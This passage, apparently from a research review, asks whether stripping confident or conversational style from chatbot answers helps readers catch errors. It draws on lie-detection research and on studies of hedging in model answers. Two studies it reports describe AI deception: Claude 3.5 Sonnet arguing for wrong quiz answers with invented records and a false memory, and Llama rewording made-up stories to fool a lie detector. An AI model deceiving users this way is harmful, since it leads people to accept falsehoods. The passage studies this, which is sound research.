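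- R_s, consistency, is how well the same cues predict the reader's judgments.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two predictions. It is high when the reader weights the cues roughly as their validity warrants.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the reader notices a valid cue that the researchers did not list.

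Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, leave C out of their analysis because earlier work had found it to be small, about 0.08 on average. One of the studies they cover shows why the other terms are useful. Three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides, and the correlation between their judgments and the patients' survival was −0.001. That number alone doesn't show whether the slides contained no information about survival, in which case R_e would be low, or the pathologists misread them, in which case G would be low. The same two explanations arise in lens-model studies of lie detection, where lies may offer few valid cues or people may use the wrong ones.

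Language models can misread cues as well. Laubrock asked several small models whether hotel reviews were genuine. Fifteen features of the text predicted this moderately well (R_e = 0.56). After post-training, all the models tended to judge long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no correlation with being genuine (0.03). Their judgments did not reflect the use of first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (−0.33). Post-training lowered G, which measures how well a model's use of cues matches their validity, from 0.83 to 0.26 in one model but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in another.

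The equation also shows that stripping can help one reader and hurt another. Suppose two readers each have an R_s of 0.8, the cues in a chatbot's answers have an R_e of 0.5, and C is zero. The first reader, with perfect matching (G = 1), would have an achievement of 0.40. The second, with a G of 0.5, would have 0.20. Now suppose stripping removes some valid cues, lowering R_e to 0.3, but also removes the cues the second reader misjudged, raising that reader's G to 0.9. The second reader's achievement rises slightly to 0.22, while the first reader's falls to 0.24.

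Lens-model studies are based on correlations, so they show which features a reader's judgments follow but not which ones cause them. If a chatbot's confident answers also tend to be long, a reader who cares only about length will appear to be judging by confidence. To find out what effect a cue has, researchers have to change the wording and see whether the judgments change.

### Why an ideal reader never gains from stripping

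In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called a source of information α more informative than a source β if, in any decision, every expected loss attainable with β is also attainable with α. This is always true if someone can produce β from α by a process that has no access to the truth, such as blurring a photograph, because anyone who has the sharp photograph can blur it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the blurred one.

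Blackwell also proved the converse for cases with two possibilities, such as true and false. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) notes that the comparison then depends only on the two kinds of error. In the terms used for readers A and B, α is more informative than β if it allows at least as high a hit rate at every false-alarm rate.

An editor who strips the style from a finished answer, working only from its text, can remove information but cannot add any. Stripping therefore cannot help an ideal reader, who could ignore the style unaided, and it may harm them. An ideal reader here is one who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to combine new evidence with earlier beliefs, and then takes the best action given those beliefs. This result ignores the time it takes to read the extra words.

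Many real ways of making answers neutral do more than blur them. An editor who checks facts or adds a source brings in new information, and a model asked for a neutral answer from the start may make different claims. In these cases Blackwell's result doesn't guarantee that either version is better, and often neither will be better for every purpose. In the example of the hedges and impossible dates, the better cue depended on how many answers the person could check. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about medical classification, where the value of better information depends on how sure a doctor has to be before intervening.

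### How a real reader can gain

A reader who gives a valid cue too much weight can do better without it. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 true answers and 20 false ones. It words 60 of the true answers and 10 of the false ones boldly, so boldness is a valid sign of truth. Twelve of the false answers and four of the true ones contradict themselves. Among the true answers, bold and plain ones contradict themselves equally often, and the same holds among the false answers. Accepting a false answer does 8 points of harm, and rejecting a true one does 1.

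Under these assumptions, the ideal reader accepts an answer only if it is bold and does not contradict itself. A trusting reader accepts every bold answer and checks only the plain ones for contradictions. If stripping removes the boldness, both readers accept every answer that does not contradict itself.

| Reader and wording | Falsehoods accepted | Truths rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
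| Ideal reader, original wording | 4 | 23 | 55 |
| Ideal reader, stripped wording | 8 | 4 | 68 |
| Trusting reader, original wording | 14 | 1 | 113 |
| Trusting reader, stripped wording | 8 | 4 | 68 |

Stripping costs the ideal reader 13 and saves the trusting reader 45. (The ideal reader's d′ actually rises from 1.40 to 1.90 with stripping, even though the decisions get worse. With only two yes-or-no cues, plausibility doesn't follow a bell curve, so d′ is a poor guide and the costs are a better one.)

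*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for this accounting. It takes the value AI advice would add to what people already know if they used it perfectly, then subtracts a penalty for using it badly. In the example, a perfect user would gain 13 from the boldness, but the trusting reader's misuse of it subtracts 58, for a net loss of 45.

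Amin and colleagues study the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. A doctor may treat an AI's recommendation as independent support for a diagnosis when the AI relied on a test result the doctor has already seen. In their mathematical model, this mistake can make an informative recommendation worse than none. Readers could make a similar mistake with style if they treat an answer's boldness and length as two separate reasons to believe it when training on approval produced both.

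Some misreadings do more harm than others. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that people who overreact to information can end up worse off than if they had none. People who underreact, moving only part of the way toward the correct belief, are never worse off than with no information, but they can still do worse with more information than with less.

Whitmeyer shows this with a choice that gains 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so acting is worthwhile only above 60% confidence. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and always moves half as far as the evidence warrants. Evidence that warrants 75% confidence brings this reader to 62.5%, which is enough to act. Suppose a more detailed source then splits that evidence into a weaker kind that warrants 62.5% and a stronger kind that warrants 87.5%. The weaker kind brings the reader to only about 56%, so the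 reader doesn't act even though acting would be worthwhile, and the average gain falls from 5 to about 4.6. Stripped answers still contain some cues, so even a reader who takes hedges too lightly might be better off without the hedges.

The arguments for and against stripping disagree about whether readers lose more by misusing style cues than they gain from having them. To test this, an experiment has to give people true and false answers in both the original and stripped wording, then compare their decisions. Showing that a cue is valid isn't enough, because boldness was valid in the example and still hurt the trusting reader. It also isn't enough to show that readers respond to the cue, since the ideal reader responded to it and benefited.

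Such an experiment would also test the example's assumption that the trusting reader treats stripped answers like plain ones and starts looking for contradictions. If flat, encyclopedic prose sounds authoritative, this reader may treat every stripped answer like a bold one and accept all 20 falsehoods. Stripping would then raise the loss from 113 to 160.

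## Whether wording gives away a human lie

Psychologists have studied for decades whether the way people speak or write shows that they are lying, a problem close to that of style and error. In a typical experiment, college students make true and false statements about their opinions or about something they have done or seen. Other people watch, hear or read the statements and try to pick out the lies.

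People are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 reports and 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The judges accepted 61% of the truths and 52% of the lies. These rates show a slight bias toward acceptance and give a d′ of about 0.24, compared with 0.78 for the weaker of the two invented readers in the previous section. No group of judges averaged better than 73%, and people whose jobs involve spotting lies did no better than others.

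The studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they could tell lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also rejected more true statements.

Bond and DePaulo also found that judges who saw silent video did no better than guessing. Judges who read transcripts did better, and about as well as those given recordings with sound, which suggests that most of what people can detect is in the words. In five comparisons, people who read transcripts were more suspicious than people who watched the recordings, but not significantly better or worse at telling truths from lies. A transcript resembles a stripped answer in that it removes the speaker's delivery, but it keeps every hedge and detail, so the comparison can't show what happens when an editor changes the words.

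Judges did slightly worse when speakers had time to prepare. They did somewhat better when they had already seen or heard the speaker, getting 55.9% right instead of 52.3%. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may have a similar advantage, as long as its answers don't all sound alike.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

One explanation for these results is that people look for the wrong signs. People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). In *Cues to deception*, DePaulo and colleagues (2003) pooled 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found little support for such beliefs. Many of the cues had little or no visible connection with lying. Some of the clearer differences were in what people said. Liars were less forthcoming, and their stories were less convincing and contained fewer of the ordinary imperfections found in honest accounts.

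The other explanation is that people look for the right signs but the signs are too weak. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations in four meta-analyses. They first used 153 samples of speakers to find which of 66 cues correlated with judges' suspicions. They then compared the results for 57 of these cues with DePaulo and colleagues' data on actual lying. The table lists some of the cues most relevant to written text. A positive number means the cue was more common in lies, or in statements that judges took for lies.

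| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with judges' suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming to contradict oneself | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Logical structure | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Length | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Most of the cues that made judges suspicious did point toward lying, but only faintly. Across all 57 cues, the average strength of the connection was 0.25 for suspicion and 0.09 for lying. This gap is not a mistake in itself, because judges who have nothing but cues to go on will naturally follow them more closely than the truth does. The worst mismatch in the table is competence. Judges strongly distrusted people who seemed incompetent, although incompetence had almost no connection with lying. (The figure for lying comes from only 90 speakers.)

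Comparing cues across different studies is risky, so Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison in 25 samples that had data on both lying and suspicion. The match was even better there, with a correlation of 0.72 across cues, up from 0.59. Finally, they put the pieces into the lens equation, leaving out the term C:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judgment accuracy is low (0.21) mainly because the cues predict lying poorly (0.36). Judges are also somewhat inconsistent (0.63), but they weight the cues almost as well as they could (0.93). Teaching them perfect weights would raise their accuracy only to 0.23. In other areas of judgment, cues predict the truth at an average of 0.80. If the cues to lying predicted it that well, the same judges would reach 0.47.

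Hartwig and Bond could not measure the 0.93 directly. They calculated it from the other three numbers, so any error in those affects it. Using the median study instead of the weighted average for the two middle terms lowers it to about 0.75. Hartwig and Bond get 0.73 to 0.86 if they assume that C has the small positive value it usually has elsewhere. Even so, people use cues better than their reputation suggests. For human lies, stripping would therefore mostly remove signs that readers interpret correctly, but the loss would be small because those signs help them so little.

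The true connections may be weaker still. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many published cue effects. The 24 samples behind the figure for detail averaged 37 speakers each, and in a sample that size a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.05 and journals published only significant results, those results would all overstate it at least sixfold. The pooled figure for detail is only 0.20, so it must include some nonsignificant results, but it is hard to know how many were never published.

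Hedging is one cue to lying that did not hold up. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues had found that facial expressions, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "maybe" and "I guess" could together separate honest from deceptive public appeals with 90% accuracy. These signs failed when ten Brinke tried them on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

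### The case for detail

The best evidence that people can detect lies comes from experiments that Verschuere and colleagues published in 2023. Judges who relied only on how detailed a statement was did better than judges who were free to use any cue.

This is surprising, given the pooled figures. A judge who followed detail perfectly and ignored everything else would have an accuracy equal to the correlation between detail and honesty, which averages 0.20. That is almost the same as the 0.21 people achieve without any instructions. For the instruction to help, either detail must have been a better cue than usual in these statements, or the judges must have been better at recognizing useful detail than the researchers behind the pooled figure. In the 25 samples where Hartwig and Bond compared lying and suspicion directly, the best single cue had an average correlation of about 0.37 with lying.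 A judge who knew in advance which cue that was, and used only that one, would do much better than people normally do. But the 0.37 is inflated, because some cue will always come out on top by luck.

If detail is the most useful cue to honesty, shortening a person's statement could remove the best evidence in it, such as the street name, the time of day and the order of events. Length by itself had almost no connection with lying, so cutting repetition would do little harm.

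### Lies in written arguments

Most of this research is about people describing events or giving opinions aloud, while chatbots mostly explain things in writing. The closest human equivalent is in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025), where people were asked to write arguments for a given statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. The study used three collections of arguments, two in German and one in English. For two of the three, the writers reported their beliefs both before and after writing, since arguing for something can change a person's mind.

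Lists of the verbal signs of lying usually include hedges such as "maybe" and often include boosters such as "definitely". Other common entries are fewer details, fewer first-person pronouns and more negative emotion. Velutharambath and colleagues measured most of the usual cues and found only negligible correlations with deception in all three collections of arguments. Software that had detected lies well in other collections performed close to chance on these. Large language models classified most of the arguments as honest, and larger models had the same bias. They tended to treat correct facts and personal opinions as signs of sincerity.

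These results seem to conflict with a 2026 meta-analysis of 3,653 trained lie detectors, which averaged 74.4% accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that such detectors learn quirks of how researchers collected the data. Some collections, for example, combine genuine hotel reviews with fake ones written on request, so a detector may learn to recognize the people who wrote the fakes without learning anything about lying. In support, they found that cues that worked in one collection often did not work in another.

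Signs of lying are hard to find in written arguments. Someone who invents a trip has no memory of it to draw on, but two people who argue that coffee is healthy can use the same facts even if only one of them believes it. Invented experiences may therefore leave traces in the text even if insincere arguments leave none.

### What rewording does to signs of lying

Rewriting may remove even those traces of a lie that a detector can find. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on short personal stories, some true and some made up. They then had people and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite stories that the detector had classified correctly and confidently. The rewriters tried to make a lie look true or a truth look like a lie without changing the meaning or changing the length by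 more than 20 words. Each had up to ten attempts and saw the detector's verdict after each one. In a separate test, Llama was asked to paraphrase each story once, with no mention of lying.

| Rewriter | Lies that then passed as true | Truths that then passed as lies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3, trying to fool the detector | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3, paraphrasing once | 35.4% | 0.8% |

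The paraphrases matter most here, because people who want neutral prose aren't trying to disguise anything. More than a third of the lies passed as true after an ordinary rewording. Pfründer and colleagues point out that some of this may be regression to the mean, since they had selected stories with extreme scores, and almost any change would tend to make those scores more moderate. But that should have affected the true stories too, and hardly any of those were classed as lies after rewording. This model's rewording seems to have removed signs of invention in particular.

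One of the made-up stories was about taking a niece out for breakfast. Llama's rewrite left out the pickup time, around 9 a.m., and changed "about an hour" of conversation to "a wonderful hour". A human rewriter kept the time and wrote more casually, and that version fooled the detector, while Llama's did not. When Pfründer and colleagues checked whether rewrites had kept the meaning, Llama's scored as well as the originals. But the check compared each text with a three-sentence summary of the original, which could easily leave out the pickup time.

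To make a truth look false, people used more words about thinking and fewer about seeing, hearing and feeling, and they did the opposite to make a lie look true. Llama shifted toward sensory words in both cases. The human pattern fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people have a fairly accurate sense of what lies sound like, even if they can't describe it.

The experiment has two large gaps. It used only one detector, so the rewrites may have removed quirks of the data instead of real signs of lying. It also didn't have people judge the rewritten stories, so it doesn't show whether readers would have found the lies harder to spot.

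### Believing by default

Pfründer and colleagues explain the lopsided results with Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people assume what they hear is true until something makes them suspicious. A rewriter only has to remove whatever might cause suspicion to make a lie pass, but has to add something suspicious to make a truth look like a lie, which is harder.

Believing statements by default works well when most of them are true, as it did for the invented reader who accepted all 100 answers. The experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled mostly used equal numbers of truths and lies, which makes the habit look worse than it would if most statements were true. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines that choice using truth-default theory.

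The theory gives critics of stripping a better argument than the average correlations do. Suppose one lie in 20 contains an absurd slip that no honest statement contains. In an experiment with equal numbers of truths and lies, the slip's correlation with lying would be only 0.16, about the same as that of logical structure. Yet anyone who noticed the slip would know the statement was a lie. An editor who removes such slips barely changes readers' average accuracy but takes away the only thing that would have made some of them check.

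Levine also argues that people discover most lies through outside evidence, such as documents, witnesses or a later confession, rather than the liar's behavior. If so, experiments that give judges only the statement leave out the main way people discover lies in everyday life.

### From liars to language models

Lie cues are usually explained by how human minds work. Making up a story and keeping it consistent takes effort, so liars may keep it short and simple. Liars who are afraid of blame may distance themselves from their words by saying "I" less often. Liars describing something they never experienced have no memory of its sights and sounds, and they have a reason to avoid names and times that someone could check.

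None of this has to happen when a language model makes an honest mistake. The model isn't hiding a truth it knows or trying to escape blame, and it has no memory of an event whether its answer is right or wrong. The correlations between cues and human lies therefore don't show how well the same cues work in chatbot answers. Detail could even mislead readers, because a model lacks a liar's reason to be vague about a name or date it has made up. Researchers would need experiments on models to find out whether model errors have signs of their own.

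Readers who trust people who sound detailed, plausible and competent will probably trust a chatbot that sounds the same way, even where those cues have lost what little validity they had.

Outside evidence works equally well against lies and honest mistakes, because it doesn't depend on what the speaker was thinking. Readers can therefore still look up the names and dates in a chatbot's answer to check it, even if their presence is no sign that the answer is true.

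## Whether wording gives away a model's error

An honest mistake by a language model may still show in its wording. A model is more likely to be wrong when it is unsure, and it has learned from text in which unsure people write "I think" and "probably". If it also hedges when it is unsure, its hedges help indicate which answers are wrong, as the second premise of the argument against stripping requires.

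### Hedges in right and wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted the hedges that models use when nobody asks how sure they are. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each question in a complete form and in a form that left out the person or thing it was about, keeping the same correct answer for both. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

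Two of the researchers then judged whether each answer was right and sorted the answers into three levels by their wording. Answers with phrases such as "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, and answers with words such as "definitely" counted as assertive. The rest went into a middle level.

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference remained after Sadi and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty and for how often each model hedged. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The three levels had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The correlation between hedging and error is about 0.18, close to the 0.14 that Hartwig and Bond reported between sounding uncertain and lying.

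The two forms of the questions show where hedges fail. The last two rows of the table follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer or asked for clarification | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Attempted answers that were wrong | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64% | 64% |
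| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 35% | 49% |

A model that answers an incomplete question has to guess what the question is about. Yet the models hedged wrong answers to these questions only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers included an assumption or a mention that something was missing. About 49% of the unhedged answers to incomplete questions were wrong.

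Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice Gemma 3's rate, while Nemotron hedged 17.5%. Gemma 4's hedges aren't necessarily more useful, because it may also have hedged more of its right answers.

Some features of the experiment may have made hedges rarer than in everyday use. The standing instruction asked for accurate and concise answers. Concise answers may leave out hedges, so these may already have been partly stripped. The three reasoning models ran at their lowest effort. All five models ran at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable next word, while chatbots usually allow some randomness. The experiment didn't include proprietary models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

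The scoring is a bigger concern. The middle level included answers with "likely" or "generally", so some of the 75.3% expressed mild doubt. The two raters' agreement about wording was at first only 0.498, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 1 after they reread their definitions and scored the answers again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team later relabeled 247 replies with help from an AI model. In addition, 14 of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Counting mild hedges separately might raise the AUROC, but it would have to rise a lot for hedges to be a reliable sign of error.

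Hedge counts also leave out the clearest way to express doubt, which is to give no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models that got about the same share of questions right. The older o4-mini gave no answer to 1% of the questions and a wrong answer to 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer to 52% and a wrong answer to 26%. Someone editing for tone has no reason to change "I don't know", so the more often models decline to guess, the more of the information about their uncertainty will survive stripping.

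### What the hedges are worth to a reviewer

Sadi and colleagues do not estimate how much these hedges would help someone looking for errors, but their data allow a rough estimate. Of 1,000 attempted answers, about 443 would be wrong and 171 would contain a hedge. A reviewer with time to check 171 answers would find about 109 errors by choosing the hedged ones and about 76 by choosing at random. Without the hedges, the reviewer would find about 30% fewer errors. But 334 of the 443 errors would be in answers without a hedge, so the reviewer would miss most of the errors either way.

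Checking the hedged answers first helps less when the reviewer has more time. With 500 checks, the reviewer would find about 242 errors this way, compared with 222 by checking answers at random.

These models were wrong unusually often, partly because some of the questions came from a test designed to draw wrong answers from models. When errors are rarer, checking hedged answers has a larger advantage over checking answers at random. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of its answers but hedges its right answers and its wrong answers at the same rates as these models did. Of 1,000 answers, about 125 would contain a hedge. Checking those would find about 25 of the 100 errors, twice as many as checking 125 answers at random, but would miss the other 75.

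A reviewer can also draw the wrong conclusion from the hedges. In the first example, someone who assumed the 829 unhedged answers were safe would accept 334 errors. Without any hedges, the same person might check more of the answers.

### Whether models sound surer when they are wrong

A popular claim is that models use more confident wording when they are wrong than when they are right. *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, a blog post by Yaseen, puts the difference at 34%, counting phrases such as "definitely" and "without question". The post gives no source for the figure, so readers can't tell which models it covers or how it was measured, and it isn't evidence for the claim.

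The data from Sadi and colleagues can't settle the question either, because only 2.1% of the wrong answers, about 11, were assertive. The models hedged more when they were wrong, but that doesn't rule out the claim, because wrong answers could contain both more hedges and more boosters than right ones, and fewer plain statements.

Even if the 34% figure were accurate, boosters would be a poor sign of error. If they appeared in 10% of right answers and 13.4% of wrong ones, for example, their AUROC would be about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

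Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes wrong answers written in "polished, hyper-confident language", but right answers may sound just as confident. If wrong answers sounded surer than right ones, readers could learn to distrust confidence, and stripping it would remove a warning. Apart from the minority of answers with hedges, the available data fit better with right and wrong answers sounding equally sure, in which case readers lose no information when the confidence is removed.

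### From a model's uncertainty to its words

A wrong answer may come without a hedge because the model's confidence in it is high, or because the wording doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty.

Models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty, even to questions they can otherwise answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined errors on such questions, using measures of the model's certainty instead of its wording. Between 9 and 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Correct answers had higher certainty overall, but many had low certainty. So even a model whose wording perfectly matched its certainty would state some errors firmly and hedge some correct answers.

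Liu and Cohan (2026) investigated the other reason in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and told them to use a hedge when they were uncertain. To estimate how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question K more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

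confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / K)

If 3 of 10 new answers contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is 0.7. Liu and Cohan then averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which a model used a particular phrase. The average for "perhaps" is the level of confidence the word indicates when that model writes it.

This test is lenient, because a model could write "perhaps" where a person would write "almost certainly" and still pass, as long as it did so consistently. Even so, the models were not very consistent. Liu and Cohan used the model's average confidence for each phrase to predict its confidence in new sentences. The typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, for sentences from the same set of questions, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for sentences from other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

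Part of the reason is that the meaning of a phrase changed with the difficulty of the task. In ten of the 13 models, the same phrase tended to go with clearly higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. A reader who learns how much to trust a model's "perhaps" in an easy subject may therefore trust it too much in a hard one.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and much of the agreement came from that. When they left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It did not fall for one small Qwen model.

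For many models, whether they hedge is a more consistent sign of error than which hedge they use. An editor may therefore lose little information by changing "perhaps" to "probably", but loses the more dependable part by deleting the hedge.

Liu and Cohan measured the consistency of a model's answers, not their accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident by their formula, so a phrase could match a model's confidence perfectly and still be little help in spotting its errors.

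### Length and storytelling

Some earlier work found signs of error in features other than hedges. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were only a few words long and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They counted answers of more than three tokens (words or pieces of words) as verbose, and scored each answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. On average, verbose answers scored about 12 percentage points lower than concise ones. Longer answers have more chances to include the right words, so this scoring probably understated the gap.

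Many of the verbose answers looked like stalling. Some repeated the question or listed several candidates, and others were vague. When asked about the size of a data set, one model replied that the data set was very large, when the correct answer was 3,029. The models also tended to be less certain when their answers were longer.

The pattern had exceptions. GPT-4o did worse on all five sets of questions when it was verbose, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on two of them when it was verbose.

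Length was informative in this experiment because the models were told to be brief and did not always comply. Asking a model for short answers may therefore help users spot errors, since the answers that still come out long may be more likely to be wrong. A second model that cuts every answer to the same length would remove that sign. It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary use, because chatbots usually give people paragraphs rather than four-token answers, and because newer reward models often penalize padding, as Fein and colleagues found.

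The evidence on storytelling is weaker. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, trained a classifier on Reddit posts to score from 0 to 1 how much a text resembles a story. They applied it to three collections of dialogue in which some replies contained made-up information.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies with made-up information | Their average score | Average score of accurate replies |
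|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Made-up replies were more like stories in all three datasets, but the gap was tiny for ChatGPT's replies in HaluEval. If the scores are normally distributed, their averages and spread imply an AUROC of about 0.65 for the human replies in FaithDial and only 0.53 for HaluEval. Cutting the story-like quality from ChatGPT's replies would therefore have removed almost no information about which ones were false.

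Some anecdotes may still be useful to a reader because they contain clues, like the pianist in the knuckle-cracking example, that a classifier can't detect by scoring how much a text resembles a story.

### Models that argue for wrong answers

A model's situation is more like a human liar's when it misleads someone on instruction than when it makes a mistake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Before each question, the partner received secret instructions to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The most persuasive human partners could win a bonus.

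| Partner | True advice followed | False advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Person | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people with both true and false advice, especially false. In a second experiment, another model, DeepSeek V3, was more persuasive than people only when its advice was false.

In the first experiment, Claude's messages averaged 29 words and people's averaged 13. Across both experiments, people used hedges about 40% more often than the models did, while the models used more maximizers, such as "absolutely" and "completely". Claude's heavier use of maximizers statistically accounted for part of its advantage. But Liu and colleagues didn't test different wordings of the same arguments, so the maximizers may just have accompanied better arguments. Their word list also lacked "definitely", which Claude used several times in the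 published conversations, so the count probably understates how emphatic Claude was.

The word counts compare models with people, so they can't show whether Claude's wording changed when it argued for a wrong answer. For stripping persuasive style, the comparison between a model's true and false advice is more important.

The published conversations give a few hints. When Claude argued correctly that Edvard Munch painted *The Scream*, it described the picture and mentioned an auction price. When it argued falsely that Martin Luther's first name was Luther, it cited monastery records and early letters. Both arguments were specific and sounded confident. Human liars tend to give less detail than honest people, but Claude seems to have invented detail easily.

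One of the false arguments does contain a clue. Claude tried to persuade a quiz taker that Darwin had not sailed on the *Beagle* by saying it remembered this from a history of science class. About 91% of Claude's quiz takers suspected that their partner was an AI, which gave them a reason to doubt such a memory. An editor who removed personal anecdotes would have removed the clue and left the false claim.

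Quiz takers also seem to have become better at resisting Claude's false advice. They followed it less as the quiz went on but followed its true advice about as often as before, so they did not simply become more suspicious. Human partners stayed about equally persuasive throughout. Claude's wording may have helped people, since Claude repeated its sentence patterns and rhetorical devices more than human partners did. People who caught Claude arguing for something they knew to be false may also have begun to rely more on their own knowledge, which would protect them regardless of the wording. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rewrite Claude's arguments in neutral prose and see whether people still improved.

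## How readers respond to fluent, warm and polite answers

People who want neutral prose worry that readers trust a pleasant answer more than they should. Most experiments with chatbots support this concern, but many measured only how credible an answer seemed, not how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

### Fluent mistakes and curt facts

Users gave an eloquent chatbot with incorrect information the same high ratings as a curt one with correct information, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

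This kind of tie does not show that readers can't tell truth from error. Suppose people rated four kinds of answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 8 | 6 |
| Curt | 6 | 4 |

Here too, readers rate fluent wrong answers the same as curt correct ones, but when the style is the same, they rate the correct answer two points higher. Fluency confuses readers about which answer is right only when the answers differ in fluency, for example when they compare a chatbot's reply with a terse reference page. If a chatbot always writes fluently, its users never have to make such a choice between its answers. Equal ratings could also come from readers who notice neither fluency nor errors.

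Curt wording could still help a reader who accepts any answer rated 6 or higher, because that reader accepts every fluent answer but only the correct curt ones. Raising the threshold to 8 for fluent answers would work equally well, if the reader thought of it.

Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, found a similar link between style and credibility when U.S. adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. People found answers with a more positive tone and richer content more credible, although their own characteristics, such as how far they accepted the scientific consensus, mattered more. Wang didn't control the tone of the answers, so people may have been responding to something else that accompanied a positive tone, such as agreement with their views.

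### A conversational health assistant

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, controlled the wording of the answers, but all the answers were false. They told 477 people that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a list and received misinformation, worded more conversationally for some people than for others. One false claim, reported by McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who received the more conversational answers trusted the assistant more and were more likely to find its information credible.

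Liao and Sundar explain this by what people think of machines. Many people assume that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Conversational wording made people rely less on this assumption, and trust rose. If they are right, the less conversational version reminded people that they were dealing with a machine, but didn't help them see what was wrong with the claim about ginger. The same reminder would also have made them doubt good advice, but the experiment can't show this because it used only false answers.

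The assistant also came in four versions. One had no warning or way to check its answers, and another had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had an optional button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, and the fourth required users to press such a button before going on. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those for whom it was optional did so.

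In this experiment, less conversational wording lowered trust in false advice, but the warning icon didn't. This matters because a warning label would seem to be an easier substitute for stripping persuasive style if neutral wording only made readers more suspicious. The results for the optional button are harder to interpret because the people who chose to press it may already have been suspicious. The required button avoids that problem.

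### Warmth and agreement with wrong answers

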